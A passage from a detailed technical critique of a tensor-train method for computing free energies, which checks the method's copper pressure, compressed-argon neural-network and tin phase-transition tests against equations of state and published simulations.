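with K₀ = 127.61 GPa, ρ₀ = 8.939 g/cm³, a = 8.151, b = −14.452 and c = 49.034. At 9.49 g/cm³, x is 0.9803, the fraction is 0.02054 and the exponential is 1.168. The pressure is then 382.8 × 0.02054 × 1.168, or 9.2 GPa. The upper and lower fits that Kraus and colleagues supply for their uncertainty give 9.5 and 8.8 GPa. The middle density comes out at 4.2 GPa and the lowest at almost exactly zero.

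A simpler formula gives nearly the same result. *EoSAlign* (Pease, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for comparing pressure scales, lists the Birch–Murnaghan equation, whose second-order form uses only the bulk modulus and the change in volume. With a bulk modulus of 137 GPa, this form also gives a pressure of 9.2 GPa at the highest density.

This is about 90,000 atmospheres, roughly the pressure 300 km below the Earth's surface, but it is low for high-pressure physics. Liu and colleagues use "very extreme pressure" for tens of megabars, which is thousands of gigapascals. McCoy, Knudson and Root developed copper as a standard for measuring the speed of sound above 400 GPa. *Extended X-ray absorption fine structure of dynamically-compressed copper up to 1 terapascal* reports the temperature, density and local structure of copper at up to 1,000 GPa. Kraus and colleagues compressed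 copper to about 17 g/cm³, nearly twice its normal density.

Pease and colleagues note that published pressure scales differ by more than 10 GPa above 100 GPa. That difference is larger than the whole room-temperature pressure range of the copper test. Laboratory data already cover most of this range. *Thermal Equation of State of Copper Studied by High P-T Synchrotron X-ray* reports x-ray measurements of copper's volume up to 8.1 GPa and 1100 K. The published abstract's "gigapascal range" is therefore an accurate description of the copper test, unlike the headlines' "extreme pressure."

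### Static and thermal pressure

In the rank-one formula, ln Z is −βU₀ + 3N ln I, where U₀ is the energy of the motionless crystal and I is the one-dimensional integral along the fiber. The pressure therefore has two parts:

$$P = -\frac{dU_0}{dV} + 3N kT\,\frac{d \ln I}{dV}.$$

Any method that uses the same potential gives the same static pressure, so only the thermal pressure tests the integration.

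The Grüneisen parameter γ, the ratio of thermal pressure to thermal energy per unit volume, gives the size of the thermal part. Kraus and colleagues use 2.0 for copper at normal density, and their fit to shock data falls to about 1.67 at 9.49 g/cm³. The thermal energy of a classical crystal is 3kT per atom, which for copper at 300 K and normal density is an energy per unit volume of 1.05 GPa. The thermal pressure is twice that, about 2.1 GPa. Subtracting the thermal part from the measured total gives an estimate of the static part.

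| Density (g/cm³) | Total pressure near 300 K (GPa) | Thermal part (GPa) | Static part (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 | 0.0 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| 9.21 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 9.49 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 7.3 |

The thermal part grows in proportion to the temperature, and an independent calculation supports its size. In *Ab Initio Phase Diagram of Copper*, Baty, Burakovsky and Errandonea (2021) calculated that copper with a density of 9.76 g/cm³ melts at 2220 K and 26.5 GPa. The curve of Kraus and colleagues gives 14.7 GPa for the same density at 298 K. The difference is 11.8 GPa, or about 1.8 GPa for every 300 K.

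These figures are for real copper, and the pressure in the model crystal may differ by about 2 GPa. Fits of this kind usually place the energy minimum of the motionless crystal at the measured lattice parameter. If this one does, the static pressure at 8.94 g/cm³ is close to zero, and the simulated pressure at 300 K is about 2 GPa, almost all of it thermal. The simulated pressure at the highest density would then be about 11 GPa.

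On either reading, the uncompressed crystal is the hardest of the three pressure tests. Its total pressure depends on getting the thermal part right, whereas at 9.49 g/cm³ the static part supplies about four-fifths of the total near room temperature. Compression also makes the integral easier for a method that starts with the location of the peak. The fitted γ implies that compressing copper from the lowest density to the highest makes its vibrations about 24% stiffer and reduces their amplitude by about 10%. The atoms then stay closer to their sites, where the bonds behave more like ideal springs. Heating makes the integral harder, because the atoms swing further, and raises the thermal share of the pressure.

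This is why the temperature range matters. If the rank-one thermal pressure were off by 10%, slightly less than in the two-spring example, the error at 300 K and the highest density would be 0.2 GPa, or 2% of the total pressure. That is about the width of a plotted symbol on an axis that runs to 10 or 15 GPa, so a reader could reasonably call the agreement excellent. At 900 K, the same relative error would be almost 0.6 GPa, which would be visible on the plot.

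The error should be smaller in copper because neighboring atoms supply most of the forces in a close-packed metal, and all the neighbors of an atom are at the same distance. Nearly all the effective springs therefore stiffen in about the same proportion when the crystal shrinks. The rank-one formula gets the overall stiffness wrong but its relative change with volume nearly right, and the pressure depends only on that change. So the good agreement that Truong and colleagues report is plausible at high temperatures too, though it is partly due to the choice of metal.

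The free energy has no such protection. A rough estimate comes from the Debye model, a standard approximation in which the number of vibrations at frequency ω grows as ω² up to a maximum. The exact free energy of a crystal with ideal springs depends on the average of ln ω², while rank one uses the logarithm of the average of ω². For the Debye model, this makes the rank-one free energy too high by

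$$\tfrac{3}{2}kT\left[\ln\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right] \approx 0.23\,kT \text{ per atom},$$

or about 6 meV at 300 K. As in the two-spring example, this error drops out of the energy, and out of the pressure too if all the vibrations stiffen together. Both copper plots could therefore show near-perfect agreement while the free energy was off by this amount, and Truong and colleagues did not compare free energies for copper.

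## Argon compressed to about twice its normal solid density

In the 2025 article, Truong and colleagues found rank one insufficient only for argon. They used the same face-centered cubic lattice and simulation settings as for copper, but took the forces from a neural network. The test crystals had densities of 3.23, 3.35 and 3.48 g/cm³, which is 1.8 to 2 times the density of solid argon at low temperature and ambient pressure (about 1.77 g/cm³).

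### The corresponding pressures

Dewaele, Rosa and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and equation of state of face-centered cubic and hexagonal close packed*, squeezed argon between two diamonds to 114 GPa at room temperature and measured the volume per atom with X-rays. Compressed argon is stiff enough to carry uneven stress, which distorts such measurements, so they grew some of the crystals inside a softer argon–neon compound. They describe the pressure as the sum of a static and a thermal part:

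$$P = 3K_0\,\frac{1-x^{1/3}}{x^{2/3}}\,\exp\!\left[\tfrac{3}{2}(K_0'-1)(1-x^{1/3})\right] + \frac{3\gamma kT}{V}\,D\!\left(\frac{\theta}{T}\right), \qquad x = \frac{V}{V_0}.$$

Here V is the volume per atom, V₀ = 38.0 Å³ (one ångström, Å, is 10^−10 m), K₀ = 2.65 GPa and K₀′ = 7.423. The Debye temperature θ measures how stiff the vibrations are, and the function D reduces the thermal part when T is not large compared with θ. At the highest density, x is 0.502, the static part is 18.7 GPa and the thermal part at 300 K is 0.6 GPa. The same calculation for each density gives:

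| Density (g/cm³) | Volume per atom (Å³) | Distance to nearest neighbors (Å) | Pressure at 300 K (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23 | 20.5 | 3.07 | 13.9 |
| 3.35 | 19.8 | 3.04 | 16.4 |
| 3.48 | 19.1 | 3.00 | 19.3 |

These pressures are higher than those in the copper test, and argon at these densities is stiff. The table implies a bulk modulus of about 73 GPa, roughly 27 times that of uncompressed solid argon and more than half that of ordinary copper.

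In real argon, Dewaele and colleagues saw the first traces of a hexagonal close-packed form at 4.2 to 35 GPa, depending on how they had prepared and compressed the sample. The traces grew from stacking faults, where a layer of atoms sits in the wrong position. But the hexagonal form made up only about 4% of the sample at 61 GPa, and *Toroidal diamond anvil cell for detailed measurements under extreme static pressures* reports no sign of it up to 429 GPa. A pure face-centered cubic crystal is therefore a reasonable model of argon at 14 to 19 GPa.

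### How the neural network calculates the energy

Lubbers, Smith and Barros (2017), in *Hierarchical modeling of molecular energies using a deep neural network*, introduced HIP-NN, the type of network that the team used for argon. It writes the energy as a sum over atoms and, for each atom, over a few levels of detail:

$$U = \sum_i \sum_n E_i^{(n)}.$$

Each term is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the surroundings of atom i. The network builds the features in layers. When all the atoms are of one element, the first interaction layer calculates

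$$z_{i,a} = f\Big(\sum_j v_a(r_{ij}) + b_a\Big), \qquad f(y) = \ln(1 + e^y),$$

where a labels the feature and the sum runs over all atoms j within a cutoff distance. Training determines the functions v_a and the constants b_a. Further layers process each atom's features separately. A second interaction layer then combines them with the features of the neighbors, so the energy of an atom also depends on its neighbors' neighbors. With a cutoff of 5.5 Å, two such layers reach 11 Å.

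The original HIP-NN receives only the distances between atoms. Chigaev, Smith and colleagues (2022) added information about directions in *Lightweight and Effective Tensor Sensitivity for Atomistic Neural Networks*. Truong and colleagues cite the original design in their main text and the extended one in their appendix, but do not say whether the argon network uses directions. A later version, in *Optimal Invariant Bases for Atomistic Machine Learning* (Allen, Shinkle and colleagues, 2025), can recognize any pattern of five atoms in a single neuron.

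### Training on small clusters

The training data came from MP2, a quantum-chemical method that starts from electrons moving in one another's average field and adds the leading correction for their correlated motion. That correction supplies most of the attraction between argon atoms. MP2 takes too much computing time to run on thousands of structures indiscriminately, so the team used active learning to choose them.

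The team trained eight networks and used them to simulate clusters of up to 40 argon atoms. To hold each cluster together, a weak artificial force of 0.01 eV/Å pulled atoms inward if they moved beyond a radius of 7 Å. A simulation stopped when the standard deviation of the eight force predictions exceeded 0.25 eV/Å, because such disagreement marks an arrangement that the networks have not learned. The team then added MP2 calculations for arrangements found this way to the training data. After 20 rounds they had 425 calculations, and they used 80% to train the final network, 10% to decide when to stop training and 10% to test it.

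The threshold of 0.25 eV/Å is high for argon. *Pressure-Dependent hcp-to-fcc Phase Transition Path Derived from Exact Lattice Summations* (Maltby, Robles-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.76 Å as the equilibrium distance of two argon atoms and 1.19 kJ/mol, or 12.3 meV, as their binding energy. With these values, the Lennard-Jones formula, a simple standard model of such a pair, gives a maximum attraction of about 0.009 eV/Å. The networks' predictions could hardly differ by 28 times that amount unless some atoms were colliding hard. The selection therefore favored close encounters, which is useful for modeling a compressed crystal. But at 3.0 Å, about the distance between neighbors in the compressed crystal, the same formula gives a repulsion of roughly 0.55 eV/Å, which is probably too high. The predictions could therefore differ by almost half the force between neighbors without stopping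 the simulation.

### Do the clusters cover the compressed crystal?

The 40-atom clusters mostly do not resemble the compressed crystal. A sphere of radius 7 Å has a volume of 1,437 Å³, or 36 Å³ for each of 40 atoms, which is close to the 37.5 Å³ of uncompressed solid argon. At the highest test density, the same sphere would hold 75 atoms. The force at the sphere's edge could not compress the cluster much either. That force is 0.01 eV/Å, and each surface atom occupies roughly 12 Å², so the pressure is about 0.13 GPa, a hundredth of the pressure in the test.

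An atom's immediate surroundings also differ between the crystal and the clusters. At 3.48 g/cm³, each atom in the crystal has 12 neighbors at 3.00 Å, 6 at 4.24 Å and 24 at 5.19 Å. That makes 42 within the cutoff, while an atom in the largest cluster had at most 39. The outer 24 may not matter much, since the original HIP-NN multiplies contributions from that distance by less than 1%. The 12 nearest matter more. Two atoms in a cluster can come within 3.00 Å of each other in a collision, but in the crystal all 12 neighbors are that close at once, at a distance a fifth shorter than the equilibrium separation of an isolated pair.

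Training on clusters can work for bulk matter. A related Los Alamos network, trained on MP2 calculations for clusters of up to 14 water molecules, reproduced the density and diffusion of liquid water. But those clusters resemble the liquid much more closely than a loose argon cluster resembles a crystal at 19 GPa. *Stoichiometry Dependent Properties of Cerium Hydride* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a metal and its hydrides. The networks were of the same type, also in a group of eight and with the same cutoff, and their initial training data included crystals with lattice spacings from 0.5 to 2.5 times the normal value.

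The errors that Truong and colleagues report for the argon network do not establish whether it is accurate for the compressed crystal, because the test structures were a random tenth of the set of clusters that also supplied the training data. They could have checked how much the eight networks disagreed on the compressed crystal, but they do not report doing so. Energy terms that do not shrink quickly from one level to the next would be another warning sign, since predictions tend to be less accurate in that case, according to Lubbers and colleagues.

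The comparison with molecular dynamics does not depend on whether the network describes argon correctly, because both calculations use the same network. However, a network extrapolating beyond its training data may produce an energy surface with bumps or sharp bends that real argon lacks, and these can make the integral harder to compute.

### Rank one, rank two and molecular dynamics

Truong and colleagues plot energy and pressure against molecular dynamics results, as they did for copper. Both quantities deviate from the simulations at rank one. Rank two is closer for both at all three densities. They give no numerical errors and claim only "closer agreement" for rank two, whereas for copper they called the agreement excellent at both ranks.

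The deviation in pressure is more serious than it may look on the plot. Both methods get the same static pressure from the network, so the difference comes entirely from the vibrations. In a classical calculation for real argon at 300 K, the vibrations contribute about 1 GPa, or 5 to 7% of the total pressure. If the network gives similar values, a gap of 0.2 GPa, which looks small on an axis that runs to 20 GPa, would be an error of about a fifth in rank one's thermal pressure.

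The deviation in energy is harder to explain. In a crystal with ideal springs, rank one gives the exact energy however strongly the atoms are coupled, because of equipartition. The cause must therefore be something other than ordinary coupling between vibrating neighbors, possibly anharmonic forces, some peculiarity of the network or an error in one of the two calculations.

Strong anharmonicity would be surprising in real argon under these conditions. Dewaele and colleagues found that a quasi-harmonic model, in which the atoms vibrate on ideal springs whose stiffness depends only on volume, describes argon well from 10 to 296 K. Their formula gives a Debye temperature of 349 to 394 K at the three test densities. At 300 K, the atoms would therefore typically move about 0.09 Å from their lattice sites along each axis, only 3% of the distance between neighbors.

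### Does a potential that is not a sum over pairs need a higher rank?

The team says rank two is needed because of the form of the potential. They write that they used the argon network mainly to show that "higher order tensor integrations are required for modeling non-pairwise potential energy surfaces."

Their other two tests contradict this as a general rule. Neither the copper potential nor the tin potential is a sum over pairs, yet the team judged rank one sufficient for both. The first layer of HIP-NN has the same structure as the bonding term for copper, since both add up a function of distance over the neighbors and then apply a nonlinear function to the total. The second layer only makes the dependence on neighbors more complicated.

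There is also a theoretical objection. For small displacements u from the lattice sites, any smooth potential takes the form

$$U \approx U_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\, u_k u_l,$$

which couples the coordinates only two at a time. A network and a set of springs between pairs of atoms can therefore lead to the same Boltzmann factor and need the same rank. Conversely, the two-atom example above had nothing but springs between pairs, and rank one was not exact for it.

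Alexandrov and Petsev prove a related result in their supplement. They split the coordinates into a left and a right group and consider a function that couples the groups only through products of one coordinate from each. The function's rank across this split is at least the rank of B, the matrix of coupling strengths, and at most that rank plus two. The theorem applies to the energy, not directly to the Boltzmann factor, but it holds whether the couplings come from a pair potential or a many-body one.

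A weaker version of the explanation could still be right, in which many-body forces produce anharmonic couplings that rank one misses. Maltby and colleagues find that many-body interactions in argon grow more important under compression. But Dewaele and colleagues note that simple pair potentials reproduced argon's high-pressure equation of state in the 1980s. The training data also lack one of the best-known non-pairwise effects in argon, the Axilrod–Teller–Muto force among three atoms, because it first appears one order beyond MP2.

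The argon test cannot isolate the cause, because it differs from the copper test in material, degree of compression and type of potential. A cleaner experiment would keep the crystal and density fixed and change only the potential. Maltby and colleagues could do this by running their pair potential, fitted to accurate calculations for two argon atoms, with and without the three-body force. If adding that force markedly increased the error of rank one, the result would support the team's explanation.

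### Other possible causes

The following possibilities are conjecture, and none of the published results tests them.

One is a kink in the energy. The extended version of HIP-NN sums vectors that point from an atom to its neighbors, each with a learned length, and uses the length of the sum. In a perfect face-centered cubic crystal, every neighbor has a partner on the opposite side, so the vectors cancel. If the atom moves a small distance x along one axis, the sum's length grows in proportion to |x|. The energy can then contain a term a|x|, which has a sharp corner at the lattice site.

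The rank-one fibers run through that corner, although atoms in a moving crystal almost never do. For one atom in a fixed cage with energy ½κr² + ar, where r is its distance from the site and a is small, the corner adds ½a⟨r⟩ to the average energy. Rank one treats the three axes separately and so replaces r with |x| + |y| + |z|, whose average is 1.5 times as large, so it overestimates the corner's contribution by 50%. Unlike the error from ordinary coupling, this one would appear in the energy as well as the pressure. It can arise only if the argon network uses directions and the program does not smooth the corner.

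The simulations may also contribute to the deviation. As with copper, the runs were short and the team mentions no settling period. If the atoms started exactly on their lattice sites, the early part of each run would lower the average potential energy. Random noise is a less likely cause, because the deviation appears at all three densities.

The improvement at rank two needs a separate explanation. The second pivot, the crystal shifted by δ, can help only through mixed arrangements, in which just part of the crystal has shifted. These have very little weight in a large cell. If 256 atoms are joined by springs between nearest neighbors, shifting half of the crystal by δ along each axis strains 256 bonds with periodic boundaries. The energy is 32kT(δ/σ)², where σ is the typical displacement of one atom along one axis while its neighbors stay fixed. At δ = σ, the Boltzmann factor of this arrangement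 is e^−32, or about 10^−14, of its peak value. The second pivot would add practically nothing for cuts near the middle of the chain.

A much smaller δ would avoid this problem. The team may instead have calculated the matrices for one cut, where only a few coordinates shift, and reused them for the rest. Their remark that the matrices are identical in cubic crystals suggests this. In that case, the formula would no longer be the rank-two cross approximation of the actual Boltzmann factor, and its success with argon would be weak evidence about the rank the factor needs. Without the value of δ, it is also unclear whether the improvement holds for a range of shifts or only for one.

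### Agreement with simulation and agreement with argon

Like the copper test, the comparison with molecular dynamics tests the integration and not the potential. In its release, Los Alamos National Laboratory states that THOR reproduces the laboratory's best simulations, which is consistent with this distinction. Its claim that THOR works "seamlessly" with machine-learned models is more doubtful, because argon was the only test that used such a model and the only one in which the simplest form of the method fell short.

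Truong and colleagues did not compare their results with real argon, though they could easily have done so. Dewaele and colleagues had published an equation of state for argon four years earlier, partly so that others could check calculations against it. It gives pressures of 13.9, 16.4 and 19.3 GPa at the three densities. Truong and colleagues presented the network as a test of the integration method, not as an accurate model of argon.

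Such a comparison would be approximate because MP2 is not exact, the network extrapolates from loose clusters, and it cannot directly represent the attraction between atoms more than 5.5 Å apart. The attraction constant that Maltby and colleagues use implies that this attraction lowers the pressure by about 0.4 GPa at the highest density. The network may account for part of this effect indirectly, since many training clusters were wider than 5.5 Å.

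Both calculations also treat the atoms as classical particles. This causes a moderate error at 300 K, where the Debye temperatures above imply a quantum vibrational energy 7 to 9% higher than the classical value. At 100 K, the quantum value is more than 50% higher. Molecular dynamics and the tensor train both leave out this extra energy, so they could agree perfectly at low temperature and still be wrong about argon.

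## The transition between two crystal forms of tin

Tin is the only material for which Truong and colleagues used the free energy. For copper and argon they compared energies and pressures, which can be right even when the free energy is several meV per atom too high. For tin they calculated the temperature at which one crystal form changes into the other at a range of pressures, and that temperature depends directly on free energies.

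At ambient pressure, the stable form of tin below 13.2 °C (286 K) is gray tin (α-tin), a semiconductor with the crystal structure of diamond. Above that temperature, it is white tin (β-tin), the familiar metal. White tin is body-centered tetragonal, so two axes of its repeating cell are equal in length and the third differs. Šesták, Mrovec and Friák (2026), in *Accurate Prediction of the α → β Phase Transformation Temperature in Tin*, note that white tin expands by 25 to 30% when it turns gray, which can make a tin part disintegrate. Engineers call this disintegration tin pest.

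The transition temperature is hard to calculate because the two forms have nearly the same energy. No experiment has directly measured this energy difference for motionless crystals. *The Tin Pest Problem as a Test of Density Functionals* (2020) estimates it at 10 to 40 meV per atom, and kT at the transition is about 25 meV. Šesták and colleagues list quantum-mechanical results from −23 to +125 meV, depending on the approximation for the electrons. A negative value would make white tin the stable form even at absolute zero.

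### Where two free energies cross

Gray tin has the lower energy. White tin has softer vibrations and therefore more entropy, so heating favors it. The stable form is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy per atom,

$$G = \frac{-kT \ln Z + PV}{N}.$$

This expression omits N! and the length Λ from the partition function. Because both forms consist of the same atoms at the same temperature, the omitted terms are equal and cancel in the difference ΔG = G_β − G_α. The boundary between the forms lies where ΔG is zero.

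Pressure favors white tin because it is denser. The measured lattice constants give a volume per atom of 34.1 Å³ in gray tin and 27.1 Å³ in white tin. The PV term therefore raises the enthalpy of gray tin relative to white tin by about 44 meV per atom for each gigapascal. That is more than the highest estimate of the energy difference, so roughly 1 GPa is enough to make white tin the stable form at any temperature. By the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, the slope of the phase boundary, dT/dP, is ΔV/ΔS. The volume falls and the entropy rises when gray tin becomes white, so the transition temperature drops as the pressure increases.

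To get Z at rank one, the team needs a single fiber for gray tin, since its three axes are equivalent. White tin needs one fiber along either of its equal axes and another along the third:

$$Z_\alpha \approx e^{-\beta U_0} I_x^{3N}, \qquad Z_\beta \approx e^{-\beta U_0} \left(I_x^2\, I_z\right)^N.$$

U₀ and the integrals differ between the two forms, of course.

Calculations for white tin also require a choice of cell shape. At a fixed volume, the cell can be taller and narrower or shorter and wider, and the best ratio of the axes may change with temperature. Truong and colleagues write that they ran molecular dynamics at fixed volume to create the starting configurations of both forms at each pressure. They do not say how they set the axis ratio or what they took from these runs. A raw snapshot would be unsuitable because its atoms have moved off their sites and each carry about 39 meV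 of extra energy at 300 K, so they presumably used the cell dimensions or averaged positions. Either way, the tensor-train calculation for tin relied on some molecular dynamics.

### The potential and its own transition temperature

The forces came from a modified embedded-atom method (MEAM) potential that Ko, Kim and colleagues built in *Atomistic Simulations of Pure Tin* (2018). In the plain embedded-atom method, the electron density at an atom depends only on how far away its neighbors are. MEAM makes it also depend on the angles between bonds, so one formula can describe both the directional bonds of gray tin and the metallic bonds of white tin.

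Ko and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to fit the potential's 14 parameters to quantum-mechanical energies and forces for 63 arrangements of atoms. Giving both forms similar weight made the potential worse overall, so they gave white tin more weight. The typical error in the energies was 44 meV per atom. The potential puts white tin 33 meV above gray tin, so the typical error is larger than the energy difference that drives the transition.

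Truong and colleagues chose a formula of this kind because the reference calculation needed so many simulations. They write that the potential is "known to accurately model" the transition temperature, but the 2018 paper does not support this. Ko and colleagues used the potential to calculate a transition at 460 ± 5 K, 174 K above the measured value. That result agreed with their quantum-mechanical calculation, which gave 470 K.

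Both of these figures come from the quasi-harmonic approximation, which Ko and colleagues suspected had caused the error. Šesták and colleagues later trained a machine-learned potential for tin and used it to calculate the transition temperature by two methods. The quasi-harmonic approximation gave 377 K. Full thermodynamic integration, which includes all anharmonic effects, gave 288 K, 2 K from experiment. Anharmonic motion lowered the free energy of white tin by about 11 meV per atom at 300 K and that of gray tin by only 2 meV. Šesták and colleagues caution that the match with experiment may be partly due to an error in the energy difference that happens to cancel.

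The 2018 potential may not shift by the same amount, but its true transition temperature is probably well below 460 K. As with copper and argon, this affects only the comparison with the real material.

### How Calphy calculates the reference boundary

To calculate the reference, the team used Calphy, a Python program that automates free-energy calculations in LAMMPS. Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe the procedure in *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations* (2021).

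Calphy first simulates the crystal at the chosen temperature and pressure to find its volume and how far its atoms vibrate from their sites. It uses the vibrations to set the spring stiffnesses of an Einstein crystal, the reference system. Rank one is exact for the Einstein crystal, so the remaining steps measure all the differences between it and the real crystal.

Instead of running a separate simulation at each value of the mixing parameter λ, Calphy changes λ continuously from 0 to 1 during one simulation and adds up the work W. Because the change takes a finite time, some of the work turns into heat. The program therefore repeats the process in reverse and takes

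$$\Delta F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{0\to1} - W_{1\to0}\right).$$

If the switching is slow enough, it loses the same amount of heat in both directions, and this loss cancels in the difference. Adding PV gives the Gibbs free energy at one temperature.

A temperature sweep then extends this value to other temperatures without a new Einstein crystal for each. It relies on a simple identity:

$$e^{-\lambda U/kT_0} = e^{-U/kT}, \qquad T = \frac{T_0}{\lambda}.$$

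Multiplying all the forces by a factor λ below 1 has the same effect on the arrangement of atoms as multiplying the temperature by 1/λ. Calphy keeps the thermostat at T₀, gradually scales down the energy and the pressure, and calculates the free energy along the whole range from the accumulated work. It sweeps in both directions here too. The free-energy curves for the two crystal forms cross at the transition temperature.

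Menon and colleagues tested the precision on iron at 1000 K, where a switching time of 50 picoseconds gave the free energy to within 0.1 meV per atom. For a model of titanium, the program and direct simulation both gave a temperature of 1150 K for the transition between two solid forms, and a Monte Carlo method gave 1152 K.

Truong and colleagues ran Calphy for both forms of tin at 41 pressures, from 0 to 2 GPa in steps of 0.05 GPa. Each run had 10,000 steps of equilibration, then a sweep from 100 to 600 K over 50,000 steps of 1 femtosecond, or 50 picoseconds for 500 K. *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026), which also uses Calphy, uses 50 picoseconds for every 150 K, so the tin sweeps were more than three times as fast. Faster sweeps lose more heat, and the loss may no longer be equal in the two sweep directions.

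Starting at 100 K also magnifies any error in the starting value of G. A sweep determines how G/T changes, so the error grows in proportion to the temperature, and an error of 0.1 meV at 100 K becomes 0.4 meV at 400 K. The team reports neither the number of tin atoms nor an uncertainty for the reference boundary.

### The rank-one boundary

The team calculated the boundary with rank one only. They plot it with the Calphy results and describe the two as in close agreement. They give no transition temperatures or numerical deviations, as with copper and argon. They state that this comparison took about 5 core-hours with the tensor train and 2560 with molecular dynamics. This ratio of about 500 is consistent with the laboratory's "more than 400 times faster".

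The comparison is coarse. The tensor-train method needs a grid in temperature and pressure, so the team fitted the Calphy transition temperatures to a grid with 25 K steps and ran the tensor train on it. If they rounded both boundaries to the grid, two results that differ by almost 25 K could be assigned to the same grid point.

The plot covers 41 pressures but contains fewer independent tests than that. With the lattice constants that Ko and colleagues report for their potential, the volume difference is 8.1 Å³ per atom, so each gigapascal raises the enthalpy of gray tin by 51 meV per atom relative to white tin. This cancels the 33 meV difference at about 0.65 GPa. A straight line from 460 K at zero pressure to absolute zero at 0.65 GPa passes 100 K at about 0.5 GPa. By this estimate, the two curves can cross within the simulated temperatures only at the lowest 11 or so pressures. At higher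 pressures, white tin is stable at all simulated temperatures, and any method that uses the same potential should find this easily.

### Kelvins per millielectronvolt

How strict a test is the boundary? Near the transition, ΔG falls with temperature at a rate ΔS. An error δ in ΔG therefore moves the crossing by

$$\delta T = \frac{\delta}{\Delta S}.$$

For the 2018 potential, the energy difference between the two forms falls from 33 meV to zero over 460 K. The average entropy difference is therefore 0.072 meV/K per atom, or 0.83k, and an error of 1 meV in the energy difference shifts the transition by about 14 K. With the potential of Šesták and colleagues, the shift is similar: anharmonic effects changed ΔG by about 9 meV and moved the transition by 89 K, or about 10 K per meV.

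| Error in ΔG (meV per atom) | Shift in temperature (K) | Equivalent shift in pressure (GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.02 |
| 1.8 | 25 (one step of the temperature grid) | 0.035 |
| 2.5 | 35 | 0.05 (one step between Calphy runs) |

The two curves cross at such a small angle that an error of only 2 meV, about a two-thousandth of the energy that binds a tin atom in the crystal, would move the boundary by more than one grid step. In this respect the tin transition is a much harder test than the energy and pressure plots for copper.

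The pressure must also be accurate, because the Gibbs free energy of each form rises with pressure at a rate equal to its volume per atom. If the team had compared gray tin at one pressure with white tin at a pressure 0.01 GPa higher, the mismatch would have added 1.7 meV to ΔG and moved the transition by 24 K. The two pressures, which the team calculated from small differences in ln Z, had to match to within about 0.004 GPa to keep this error below 10 K.

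### Errors that cancel

The boundary depends only on the difference between two free energies, so rank one can overestimate both by a large amount and still put the boundary in the right place if the two errors are nearly equal.

For ideal springs, the size of the error follows from the spread of the vibration frequencies ω. In a cubic crystal of identical atoms, rank one makes the free energy per atom too high by εkT, where

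$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\ln\langle\omega^2\rangle - \langle\ln\omega^2\rangle\right)$$

and the angle brackets are averages over all vibrations. If every vibration had the same frequency, ε would be zero. The Debye model used for copper gives 0.23. White tin isn't cubic, so the formula is only approximate for it.

Because these errors are proportional to temperature, they act like a change in entropy. With ΔE as the energy difference between the motionless crystals, the rank-one result is

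$$\Delta G_{\text{rank 1}} \approx \Delta E + P\,\Delta V - T\left[\Delta S + (\varepsilon_\alpha - \varepsilon_\beta)\,k\right].$$

If ε were larger by 0.1 for gray tin than for white tin, the entropy difference would rise from 0.83k to 0.93k, and a transition at 460 K would move down to about 410 K. The relative change is the same along the whole boundary, so the error is only 11 K at the pressure where the true transition is at 100 K. The error vanishes at absolute zero, because the end of the boundary near 0.65 GPa depends only on the energies and volumes of two motionless crystals. The plot therefore tests the integration mainly at the low-pressure, high-temperature end. Agreement to within 25 K there would mean that ε differs by no more than about 0.05 between the two forms.

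That would be notable, since the errors need not match. Compressing copper changes its vibrations but not its crystal structure, whereas the two forms of tin differ in both structure and bonding. Crystals with the diamond structure, such as gray tin, have a group of very soft shear vibrations, well separated from the hard ones in which neighboring atoms move against each other. In a crude model of such a crystal, where a third of the vibrations have a quarter of the frequency of the rest, ε is 0.82 and the rank-one free energy is too high by 21 meV per atom at 300 K. The calculated phase boundary would be right only if white tin had nearly the same error.

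The two boundaries could also agree even if neither free energy is right, though this is conjecture. Anharmonic motion stabilizes white tin, which moves the reference boundary to lower temperatures. Rank one leaves out correlated motion and may miss most of this effect, but if its ε is larger for gray tin than for white tin, that error moves its boundary in the same direction. An effect of 9 meV at 300 K, as in the potential of Šesták and colleagues, corresponds to a difference in ε of 0.35.

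The team could have tested for this with the results they already had. Calphy calculates an absolute free energy for each form, so they could have compared THOR's value with calphy's for gray tin and white tin separately at every temperature and pressure, but they published only the crossings. The agreement is good evidence that rank one gets the difference in free energy between these two forms roughly right for this potential, but it doesn't show that the method gives an accurate free energy for either one. The agreement might also be worse for a different pair of crystal forms.

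### Solids only, and two of them

The calculation can only rank the two structures the team supplied. This limitation matters for tin because the 2018 potential places three other simple structures (face-centered cubic, body-centered cubic and hexagonal close-packed) only 50 to 53 meV above gray tin, or 17 to 20 meV above white tin. *The Tin Pest Problem as a Test of Density Functionals* reports that some quantum-mechanical approximations even predict that a close-packed structure is the most stable form of tin.

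Rank one can also assign a free energy to an unstable crystal. The single atom that moves along a fiber may sit at an energy minimum even though moving many atoms together would lower the energy. In the two-atom example, take k = 3 and c = −2. The stiffness is then 1 for moving one atom alone but −1 for moving the two in opposite directions, so the arrangement is unstable. According to Ko and colleagues, several earlier MEAM potentials for tin make white tin unstable in this way. Their own potential does not at zero pressure, which makes it suitable for the test.

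A phase boundary also doesn't show how one form turns into the other, or how quickly. White tin can persist for a long time below 13 °C, and the calculation can't predict how long.

The tin runs stopped at 2 GPa, and the phase boundary probably ends below 0.7 GPa, less than a tenth of the highest pressure in the copper test. The team therefore did not test a phase transition at extreme pressure, although news reports mention the two together.

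As before, both methods treat the atoms as classical particles. Gray tin has stiffer vibrations, so quantum effects raise its free energy more. Šesták and colleagues find prominent vibrational peaks near 5 THz for gray tin and 3 to 3.5 THz for white tin. If all vibrations had these frequencies, the quantum correction at 300 K would be about 1 meV larger for gray tin, enough to lower the transition temperature by 10 to 15 K. At 100 K the difference would be about three times as large.

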